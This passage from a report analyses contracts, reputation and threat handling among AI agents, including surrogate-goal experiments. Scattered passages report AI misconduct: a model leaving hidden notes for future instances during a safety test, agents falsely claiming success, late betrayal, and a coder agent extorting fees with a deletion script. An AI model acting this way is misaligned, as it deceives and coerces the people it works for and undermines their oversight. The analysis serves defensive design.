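Despite the waiting, the contract benefits both sides. Without it, the buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor expects to earn 55, so they could not agree on a binding price. A contract with the right to leave lowers the buyer's expected cost to about 46 and raises the contractor's expected earnings to about 62.

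Exit rules vary, for instance in whether the parties decide in turn or simultaneously. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that the choice of rule doesn't affect the total expected gain if the price and penalties are set optimally for each rule, but that this result fails when the parties aren't risk-neutral. Later work by Lesser and a co-author (2011) lets agents negotiate the penalty as well as the price. That helps when nobody else knows what an exit would cost, but a party with more bargaining power could negotiate a low penalty for itself and a high one for the other party.

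### When the terms fail to bind

Precise terms won't cover events that nobody foresaw. In ContractSim, the models signed contracts without clauses for shortages, even when shortages were likely. The models added such clauses when prompted, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to satisfy. A firm could write code for routine matters, such as who pays for computing time, and name a person or an independent agent to decide the rest. The judge in CT-Bench's ordinary-language contracts had a narrower job, since it could only interpret what the players had already said.

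Some breaches leave no clear evidence. A ContractSim customer can see that dishes are missing but not whether the ingredients spoiled or the supplier never bought them. If it punishes every shortfall, it will sometimes punish suppliers for bad luck, and if it accepts every excuse, suppliers have a reason to lie. Similarly, when a payment module fails after delivery, the coordinator can't tell whether the coder tested it. The coordinator could require the coder to run its tests on the firm's own computers, which would automatically log whether they were run, though a weak test would still meet the requirement.

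Penalties also work only if the agent cares about them and can pay. Christoffersen and colleagues could put a fine directly into a learner's reward. In CT-Bench and ContractSim, the prompts gave the models a score or profit to maximise. A coder with no use for credits may leave whether the penalty is 5 or 20, and a coder with only 3 credits left can't pay either amount. The firm can require a deposit or make the company that supplies the coder liable. To test whether a penalty matters to the agent itself, the firm can raise the amount and see whether the agent leaves less often. If the amount makes no difference, the firm has to rely on permissions and resource limits.

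The parties can also agree to change a contract, which sometimes leaves both better off. With a penalty of 20 and an outside offer of 25, the coder would stay even though leaving would be better overall. If the coordinator lowers the penalty to 14, the coder can leave and get 11 instead of 10, and the coordinator receives 2 more than it loses, so both would accept the change.

The same freedom can undo a contract that a principal uses to make its agent tougher. Suppose the company that supplies the coder has agreed to fine the coder heavily for accepting less than 30. The coordinator offers 20, and if the coder refuses, neither the coder nor its company gets anything. Both would gain by cancelling the fine and sharing the 20. A coordinator that expects this has no reason to offer 30. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) analyses this problem for firms that take on debt to commit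 themselves to aggressive competition. It finds that renegotiation can undermine the commitment when the parties have the same information, but does not generally do so when one knows something the other doesn't. It also shows that some debt contracts can keep their value as commitments despite the possibility of renegotiation.

Inside a single firm, the coordinator may not need the coder's agreement to change their contract if it can edit the contract file. The firm can prevent this by letting only someone outside the team change the terms. That person then has to be available when a term turns out to be wrong, and becomes the one a dissatisfied coder has reason to press for a change.

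## Keeping terms when no contract can be enforced

A coordinator often can't prove that a coder skimped on its tests, and a coder can't stop a coordinator from editing the contract file. They may still keep their terms because each expects to gain from working with the other again. This arrangement, called a relational contract, needs no court or software to enforce it, but it depends on the two working together again, which AI agents often don't do.

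### What future work is worth

The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed business people in Wisconsin and reported in 1963 that they often left terms vague and seldom sued over disputes, partly because a lawsuit could end a useful relationship. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy later modelled such informal agreements within and between firms, and Jonathan Levin worked out in 2003 which of them can last.

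The basic condition compares one gain today with a series of later ones. Suppose the coder gains s on every future task by staying on good terms with the coordinator, and could gain g once by breaking the terms, for example by skipping the tests and collecting the full fee. If d is its discount factor, the future gains are worth ds + d²s + d³s and so on, which adds up to ds/(1 − d). The coder keeps its terms if

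d·s/(1 − d) ≥ g.

With s = 5 and g = 20, d must be at least 0.8. At d = 0.7, the future is worth only about 12, less than the 20 gained by skipping the tests, so the coder does better by skipping them.

The discount factor, d, reflects the chance of a next task as well as patience. A coder that values the next task at 95 per cent of the current one, but has only an 80 per cent chance of getting it, has a d of 0.76 and breaks the terms. If the firm deletes an instance after its task, and the instance cares only about its own payoff, d is zero and the instance will break the terms for any gain. Such an instance might still do honest work because of its training, but not because it expects future work.

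The coordinator can also gain by breaking the terms, for instance by withholding a bonus it promised for good work. Levin showed that if the two sides can pay each other, whether the terms hold depends on their combined future gain. Suppose d is 0.75, so a gain of 1 on every future task is worth 3 today. The coder gains 5 per task, worth 15 today, but could gain 20 by breaking the terms, so it would break them. The coordinator gains 15 per task, worth 45, and could gain only 10 by breaking them. If the coordinator pays the coder 2 more per task, the coder's future gains are worth 21 and it keeps the terms. The coordinator's future gains are still worth 39, more than the 12 it would gain by withholding the bonus and the extra 2.

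Baker, Gibbons and Murphy pointed out that a formal contract can weaken a relational one by giving the parties something to fall back on. If the firm's software guarantees the coder 3 of its 5 even after a breach, only the remaining 2 depends on good conduct, so d must be at least 0.91. Ownership also matters because it changes what each side can take by breaking the terms.

The threat of losing future work has to be credible to deter a coder from breaking the terms. If nobody else knows the codebase, the coordinator may prefer to keep the coder on even after catching it breaking them, and the coder can predict this.

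### What carries over when an agent is copied or reset

A human contractor who cheats a client still has the same name and memories the next day, but a coding agent may be one of 50 copies, start each task with an empty memory and receive new weights next month.

Agents sometimes try to create continuity for themselves. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. They also suggest that an agent might choose not to store information when ignorance gives it an advantage, or choose different preferences for its later self. A coordinator therefore can't rely on a memory that the coder edits in private. Someone else has to keep the record and decide whether to attach it to the model, the operator or the role.

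A record kept for the model as a whole helps predict how the next copy will act, because copies tend to act alike. But it gives a single copy little reason to keep its terms. Suppose one copy gains 20 from a breach, and the 50 copies together then lose work worth 100. The copy responsible bears only about 2 of that loss, so it still comes out ahead. The developer bears more of the loss and can retrain the model, but the record then describes weights that are no longer in use.

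The operator, the company that runs the agent, receives the fees and usually outlasts any instance of the agent, so s and g in the condition can be the company's rather than the agent's. This works even if the agent doesn't care about its own future, because the company can change the agent's instructions or replace it. Inside a single firm, though, every agent has the same operator, so nobody can use the operator's record to tell a careless coder from a careful reviewer.

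A record attached to a role, such as payments coder, can show that the role's permissions encourage breaches whichever model fills it. But a new occupant inherits a reputation, good or bad, that it did not earn. A firm could record the model version, operator and role for each task, and look up whichever is relevant.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) treats this as one case of a larger problem. Human institutions bundle together identity, skill, ownership, obligation and payment because people, unlike AI agents, can't easily separate them. Gurney and Morstatter therefore propose treating economic institutions as a design space, of which people have explored only familiar forms such as auctions and service contracts. They offer a provisional checklist that describes each institution by features such as which positions exist, who owes what to whom, and which facts persist.

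To illustrate, Gurney and Morstatter simulated 16 planning agents and an exact copy of each. The agents and copies handled 64 route-planning tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, the copy was a new supplier with its own account and duties. Under the second, it was extra capacity that the original's owner licensed out. A temporary agent with no account did each task and then disappeared. Under the third, the copy was a successor that inherited the original's standing commitment but not its balance, and shared each duty with the rest of its lineage.

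The agents completed the same tasks in the same way in all three runs, so the rules changed only who owed the work and who got paid. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a failed duty. Gurney and Morstatter accept that the simulation provides no evidence on incentives or efficiency. The condition for a relational contract suggests that a coder that can return as a new supplier with a clean record has little to lose by a breach, whereas a lineage that shares its duties may have a good deal to lose. A fuller test of this difference would need some tasks to fail.

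### Enforcement by a community, and records that agents can edit

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still have a reason to keep their terms if others will punish a breach. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this can work in a small community even when nobody knows anyone else's history. A player whose partner cheats begins to cheat later partners, those partners do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the player that started it. In a very large community, the breakdown may never reach that player, so players need some information about a partner's past.

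In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies what happens when players can edit their own records. Players from two populations meet in random pairs, and each action produces a signal, such as a review, which the player can erase before it enters the record. Later partners see the remaining signals but not how many times the player has played. Pei compares this to restaurants that bribe customers to withdraw bad reviews.

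Pei proves that very long-lived players who can erase bad signals from their records almost never cooperate, even though they have more future to protect. Such a player can always keep its present record, so its prospects never get worse. It has a reason to cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects, and it loses that reason once they are as good as they can be. A long-lived player either cooperates rarely before reaching that point or spends most of its life after it.

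The proof also gives an upper limit on the average rate of cooperation:

(1 − p)/(1 − d) × d × R/c.

Here p is the chance of surviving to the next round, R is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a round, and c is the least a player gives up by cooperating. In the earlier note-sharing game, R is 4 and c is 1. Suppose players value the next round at 90 per cent of the current one if they survive, so d is 0.9p. With an average life of 100 rounds, they cooperate at most 33 per cent of the time. With 1,000 rounds the limit is 3.6 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 0.4 per cent.

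Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation. In the equilibria Pei considers robust, however, they can do so only if cooperating lowers a player's payoff by less when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. The note-sharing game does not meet this condition, because sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 in both cases.

Pei's model is equivalent to one in which players never leave but lose their records at random, so it also fits agents whose records a platform sometimes resets. The result holds even if erasing a signal slightly lowers a player's payoff, but it depends on partners not knowing how many tasks an agent has taken on. Forty good reviews would reassure a partner who knew the agent had taken on 41 tasks, but would worry one who knew it had taken on 400. A registry of AI agents should therefore log each task when it begins, so that partners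 can see when a result is missing.

### What an identity system would have to provide

A full record is still useless if the agent can abandon it and return under another name. The Gradient Institute's framework for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes what would prevent this. It covers agents inside one organisation, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents that meet in open environments with no common authority.

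Where organisations share rules, Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a principal that any counterparty can verify. The participants also need a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and each should sign the entries for its own agents. A signature commits a coding agent's operator to the claim that the agent ran its tests, but it doesn't prove the claim.

Linking agents to their principals also helps against Sybil attacks, in which one party registers many identities that vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A reputation system that recorded each agent's principal could discount praise from agents that share one.

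A firm can easily issue identities to its own agents. In open environments nobody has the authority to do so, and people who run agents on their own machines have no obvious issuer. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards exist but that no widely trusted body issues credentials under them. Withdrawing a credential is also hard without a central provider, so current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for long-running agents. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no reputation system in use that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected for a bias towards positive reports.

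### Repetition and reputation among language models

Language models do not necessarily respond to the prospect of future dealings as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points.

In the repetition runs, the same players kept meeting. In the reputation runs, partners changed every round, and players could see what a new partner had done in its last three rounds. Both kinds of run had an 80 per cent chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues also tested two mechanisms that do bind the players. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. Under contracts, they could agree on automatic payments that depended on their actions.

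The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 per cent is what players get if all defect and 100 per cent is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
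| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records as well | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repeating the games achieved more than half of the possible gain without enforcement, though in theory it could have achieved more. The players were maximising total points, so the 80 per cent chance of another round serves as their discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 and then loses 1 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation. By the same calculation, the most demanding of the four games needs 0.625, still below 0.8. But universal defection is also an equilibrium in the repeated games, and three of the models often defected in the first round of two of the games.

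Reputation worked much less well. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of how a reputation system should work. Giving them more information about the partner's past made matters worse. This is a reason for a firm to keep the same coder and reviewer together instead of reassigning them for each ticket, although a stable pair has more opportunity to make side deals like those in SCARCE.

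Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had more success with reputation in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their agents described and scored one another, passed on gossip, and decided whom to stay connected to. Cooperation lasted in all three scenarios with this system and collapsed without it. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. The players in CoopEval could not refuse a partner, which may explain part of the difference in results, though the two studies also used different models. Ren and colleagues' agents preferred passing on praise to passing on criticism, so a registry based on their reports would make most agents look better than they were.

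Punishment can also be too harsh. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never again cooperated with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. That is a strong deterrent, but it would punish a coding agent that misread one ticket as harshly as one that cheated.

### Late betrayal and misreported work

An agent from another organisation can exploit a relationship that has gone well. Reid and colleagues warn that it might falsely claim to have finished its work. It might also build up trust and then break the agreed terms when the stakes are highest, which they call last-mile betrayal.

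The framework has little experimental support for its warnings about misreported work and last-mile betrayal. On misreported work, it cites simulations by Ren and colleagues of a prisoner's dilemma, resource sharing and an investment game, none of which involved delivering a job to a client. Manager Coercion Bench offers more direct evidence, since two of the models it tested usually claimed success falsely when they had no way to report failure. On last-mile betrayal, the framework cites only a 1982 theoretical paper by David Kreps and three co-authors, which showed that selfish players may cooperate until shortly before a game's known end if each thinks the other might always reciprocate.

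Some of the framework's other claims rest on experiments. Simulations by Piatti and colleagues support the warning that agents will exhaust a shared resource, and Zhu and colleagues found that more capable agents negotiate better deals. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking control of registries or reputation systems on a large scale.

The closest evidence on late betrayal probably comes from the ContractSim customers that withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived, although they had been told to maximise profit. Researchers have begun to build more direct tests. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that records whether an agent defects near the end, and a lending game with eight chances to default. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracks promises and deception over repeated rounds, including in groups that mix different models.

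A test with a fixed number of rounds, all with equal stakes, can miss betrayals that happen only when the stakes are higher. Suppose a coder has a d of 0.85 and gains 5 per task from the relationship, so continuing it is worth about 28. The coder keeps its terms on any number of tasks where a breach would bring 20, then breaks them on the first task where a breach would bring 40. Its goals and patience stay the same throughout, so a perfect record on the smaller tasks doesn't show how it will act on the larger one. A firm that wants to rely on the relationship has to keep the coder's gain from any one breach below 28, for instance by dividing a large job into stages and checking each before assigning the next.

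## How to make threats unprofitable

A firm can't always rely on the prospect of future work to keep a coder to the agreed terms, so it can also prepare for threats. It can reduce what the coder can withhold, commit the coordinator to refusing, or redirect the threatened harm towards something that doesn't matter.

| Response | What changes for the threatener | What the firm still bears |
|---|---|---|
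| Reduce what an agent can withhold | A refusal hurts the firm less, so the threatener can extract less | Slower work and less specialised agents |
| Commit not to concede | A threat brings no concession | The full damage if a threatener goes ahead anyway |
| Redirect the harm | Nothing, if the design works | The same concessions as before |

### Leaving an agent less to withhold

Shared records raise the coordinator's disagreement payoff. In the earlier example, they raised its share of an equal split by 17.5. If the records cost 3 per task to keep, they are worth keeping as a defence only if the coder would otherwise bargain over its position in more than about 17 per cent of tasks. A firm with fewer disputes may still want them because they also help when an instance crashes.

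Spare capacity raises the same payoff by shortening the delay. Suppose each day's delay costs the firm 10 and a new coder needs three days to catch up. A standby coder that has followed the work saves the firm 30 if the first one stops. But the standby has to read every change, and if it is a copy of the same model, it may refuse the same task. Making coders interchangeable also loses some of the benefit of specialising. If the codebase takes 200,000 tokens to read, two specialists can read half each, but two interchangeable coders must both read all of it.

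Dividing permissions limits the damage one agent can do. A coder that can edit files but not delete saved versions can destroy only what it has written since the last save. But it can create new bargaining power. If a release needs approval from both a code reviewer and a security reviewer, either can hold it up. The firm could instead accept approval from any two of three reviewers, so that no single refusal stops the release, but it would have to pay for the third reviewer.

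Checks on access also slow the work. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe two robots that share a resource. One manages the resource and can give the other fairly free access or control access tightly, for instance by requiring proof of need. Tight control makes both robots less efficient, but the manager still does better by imposing it, because the other robot gains by stealing under either policy. The example is hypothetical, so it shows the trade-off but not its size in a real AI organisation.

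### A known policy of refusal

In the earlier example, a script deletes the coder's unsaved work unless the coder's fee goes up. Suppose the coder demands a rise from 10 to 30, and installing the script costs it 2. In the first stage, the coder decides whether to install the script. In the second, the coordinator concedes or refuses, and a refusal triggers the script.

| Outcome | Coder gets | Coordinator gets |
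|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10 | 90 |
| Threat, then concession | 28 | 70 |
| Threat, then refusal | −2 | 60 |

Once the script is in place, the coordinator does better by conceding, so the coder makes the threat. But if the coder knows that the coordinator has already bound itself to refuse, a threat would leave the coder with −2 instead of 10, so it makes no threat. The coordinator then gets 90 without having to apply its policy.

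This works only if the coder gains nothing by carrying out the threat. For example, if another firm has offered the coder 15, a coordinator that refuses to match the offer is left with 60, whereas paying the 15 would have left it with 85.

The coder also has to believe the policy. If it thinks the coordinator will refuse with probability p, it expects to get 28(1 − p) − 2p from a threat, which is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.6. If the coder makes a threat because it doubts the policy, the coordinator loses 10 by sticking to it. That loss may be worthwhile if refusing convinces other coders to believe the policy.

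A firm can't assume that a language model will follow such a policy without being told to, or that it will concede only when it should. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The firm should therefore test how its coordinator responds to threats before announcing a policy.

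Refusal is harmful when the threatener has committed itself too. If the coder installed its script before learning of the coordinator's policy, the coordinator still refuses, the script runs, and the two end up with 58 between them instead of 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger in its research agenda, where two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource and neither can verify the other's commitment until both have made one. Each could promise to back down if the demands prove incompatible, but might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more. A coordinator's policy is therefore safer if the coder sees it before starting work.

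A legitimate warning can look like a threat. A coder might say it won't submit the module until someone removes real customers' card details from the test data. Suppose acting on this warning costs the firm 5 and ignoring it costs 50. A coordinator that refuses every conditional demand loses 45 each time it ignores such a warning and saves 20 each time it deters a threat to raise the fee. The policy is worthwhile only if it deters more than 2.25 threats for every warning it ignores.

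The firm can reduce this drawback by handling the coder's claim separately from any concession. The coordinator gives the coder nothing and passes the claim to a person outside the team. That person can have the card details removed but can't raise the fee, so the coder can't get more money by inventing a problem.

### Redirecting a threat with a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business, and Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless he leaves the local market.

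1. Bob chooses an event that doesn't harm him but would cost Alice as much as the adverts, such as burning $100 of her own money.
2. He makes his agent respond to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would to a threat to run the adverts. If it would give in to the adverts 30 per cent of the time, it gives in to the burning 30 per cent of the time.
3. He shows Alice convincingly that the agent works this way.
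4. Alice can now threaten to burn the money and has the same chance of getting her way.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. With an agent that refuses 70 per cent of the time, Bob's expected damage from each threat falls from $700 to zero, while Alice's prospects don't change.

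Alice has no reason to switch, however, because the two threats serve her equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about the adverts. But if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened the adverts anyway, the agent would not respond as Bob had wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses letting a cheaper surrogate threat have the same effect. For example, the agent could treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $110 on adverts, which would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't care about the money.

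Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, and Bob doesn't have to judge how likely Alice is to threaten him. But it leaves the threat as profitable as before. In the payment team, the coordinator could respond to a coder's threat to burn its own credits as it would to a threat to delete the module. The firm would keep its code but pay the higher fee just as often. Since the firm controls the coder's permissions, it would usually do better to back up the code and refuse. Surrogate goals are more useful against another company's agent, whose permissions the firm can't restrict.

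### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatened action affects neither goal.

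They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it previously responded to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. In a new conversation, it rewrites any such threat as the ordinary one. In a third conversation, it responds to the rewritten version.
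- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

A model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may also realise that nobody will suffer if it refuses. The three-step method avoids this by using separate conversations, so the model that decides whether to give in sees only the ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, that model will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal.

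The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared the probability that a model using the new method gave in to the surrogate threat with the probability that it gave in to the ordinary threat without the method. Their main measure was the average squared difference between the two, where a value of 0.001 corresponds to about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the original responses, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and gave usable results with the three-step method in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

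A surrogate goal might lead an agent to spend its principal's resources protecting banknotes when nobody has made a threat. The researchers checked for this side effect in 1,216 other scenarios, such as fires and art performances that put real money at risk. The table shows approximately how much the likelihood of saving the money changed for models that could reason before answering.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
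|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

When models had to answer without reasoning first, the simple prompt changed their behaviour by more than 10 points. It also changed how they responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods barely changed those responses. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not have the same effect on GPT-4. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

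The paper appeared in April 2026 but used much older models, including a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024. They also had to write a detailed prompt to make the models give in to some threats and ignore others, so the prompt partly shaped the responses that the methods had to match.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no threatener. It shows that a model can respond to two threats in the same way, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile adverts with its own adverts, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

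### Making conflict cheaper without predicting who would win

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how delegates bargain that leave every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would otherwise have bargained. The principals don't need to agree on who would have won or what division would be fair.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or hold back. By default the delegates have armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and reward them as if both demanding the desert still led to war.

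| What the delegates do | Each country's payoff with armies | What the delegates are paid under the new instructions | Each country's payoff under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries therefore gain whenever both delegates demand the desert, and lose nothing otherwise. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country with an army would defeat one without.

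The argument assumes that delegates ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the principals' incentives may change. A principal that expects conflict to do little harm might choose a more demanding delegate. Its counterpart would then have reason to reject the arrangement, unless it could verify that joining wouldn't lead to higher demands.

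Some improvements require only one side to change its instructions. In the two-robot example, the owner of the robot that would steal can credibly commit it not to. The owner can also have it value each possible project as it would if it were still willing to steal and the manager tightly controlled access. The manager then no longer needs to divide permissions to control access, and the robots still face the same choice between projects.

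Another approach changes what happens after talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as before but, if they reach no agreement, look for an outcome that is better for both. For example, a coordinator and another company's coder could keep their demands but agree to part without deleting the module if those demands conflict.

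*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments and outside investors. Suppose two companies' agents can each insist or yield. If both insist, each company gets −9. If only one insists, its company gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 3. The companies agree to cooperate whatever the agents choose, which always produces a total of 6. They use the agents' choices only to decide who pays whom. If both agents insist, each company must still end up with −9 from the game, so together they owe 24 to an outside investor who bought the right to this money in advance.

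If the investor expects each agent to insist one time in six, both will insist one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. The companies split the price and gain a third each, whatever their agents do. If the investor's forecast is right, the companies' combined expected payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6. Only the investor has to make a forecast, but the companies must not let the sale influence how their agents play.

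Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven game sizes. Allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. It also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to choose, because they could use payments to shift gains from one player to the other.

### Commitments that enable both cooperation and extortion

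Refusal policies, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements all depend on commitments that others can believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make such commitments "dual-use". An AI system might gain trust by committing itself to erase private information after a job, which a person can't reliably do. But credible commitments can also make extortion more effective. For example, a ransomware victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data.

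Commitments can also turn mistakes into disasters. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its threat was credible partly because people would have had little chance to stop it. Principals who want credible threats can therefore have a reason to remove people from decisions. But keeping a person involved doesn't always prevent disasters. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

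These are military cases, and Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI agents that could make such commitments were not yet widespread. But the script that deletes the coder's work requires little more than ordinary software and permission to run it.

A firm could restrict which commitments its agents may make. Hammond and colleagues point out that a commitment can serve to make a threat or to resist one, as when a state refuses to negotiate with terrorists. A ban on all commitments would therefore make it harder for targets to defend themselves. The firm could instead restrict commitments according to what they do after the other side refuses. It could prohibit scripts that respond to a refusal by destroying work, withholding finished work or reporting a colleague. It could still allow a coordinator to commit to the agreed fee, since the coder can then finish the job on its existing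 terms.

The firm could also let a person cancel a commitment. This weakens the coder's script, because a person at the firm would want to stop the deletion once the coordinator has refused. But it can also weaken useful promises. A customer that has received its goods may want to cancel the payment, much as the customers in ContractSim withheld theirs. The firm could therefore let a person stop a deletion but not the release of money that a customer has already deposited.

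Hammond and colleagues also suggest commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation would help with honest mistakes, but a coder could invent a change to renegotiate its fee. The firm can limit this by allowing renegotiation only after events that someone outside the team can verify.

A rigid defence can also rule out better arrangements later. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems or their developers may hastily make commitments that are incompatible with safe Pareto improvements. For instance, a coordinator that must reject every proposal made during a dispute couldn't agree to part ways and leave the module intact. The firm could make an exception in the policy for changes that reduce the damage from a failed deal without giving the coder a larger share.
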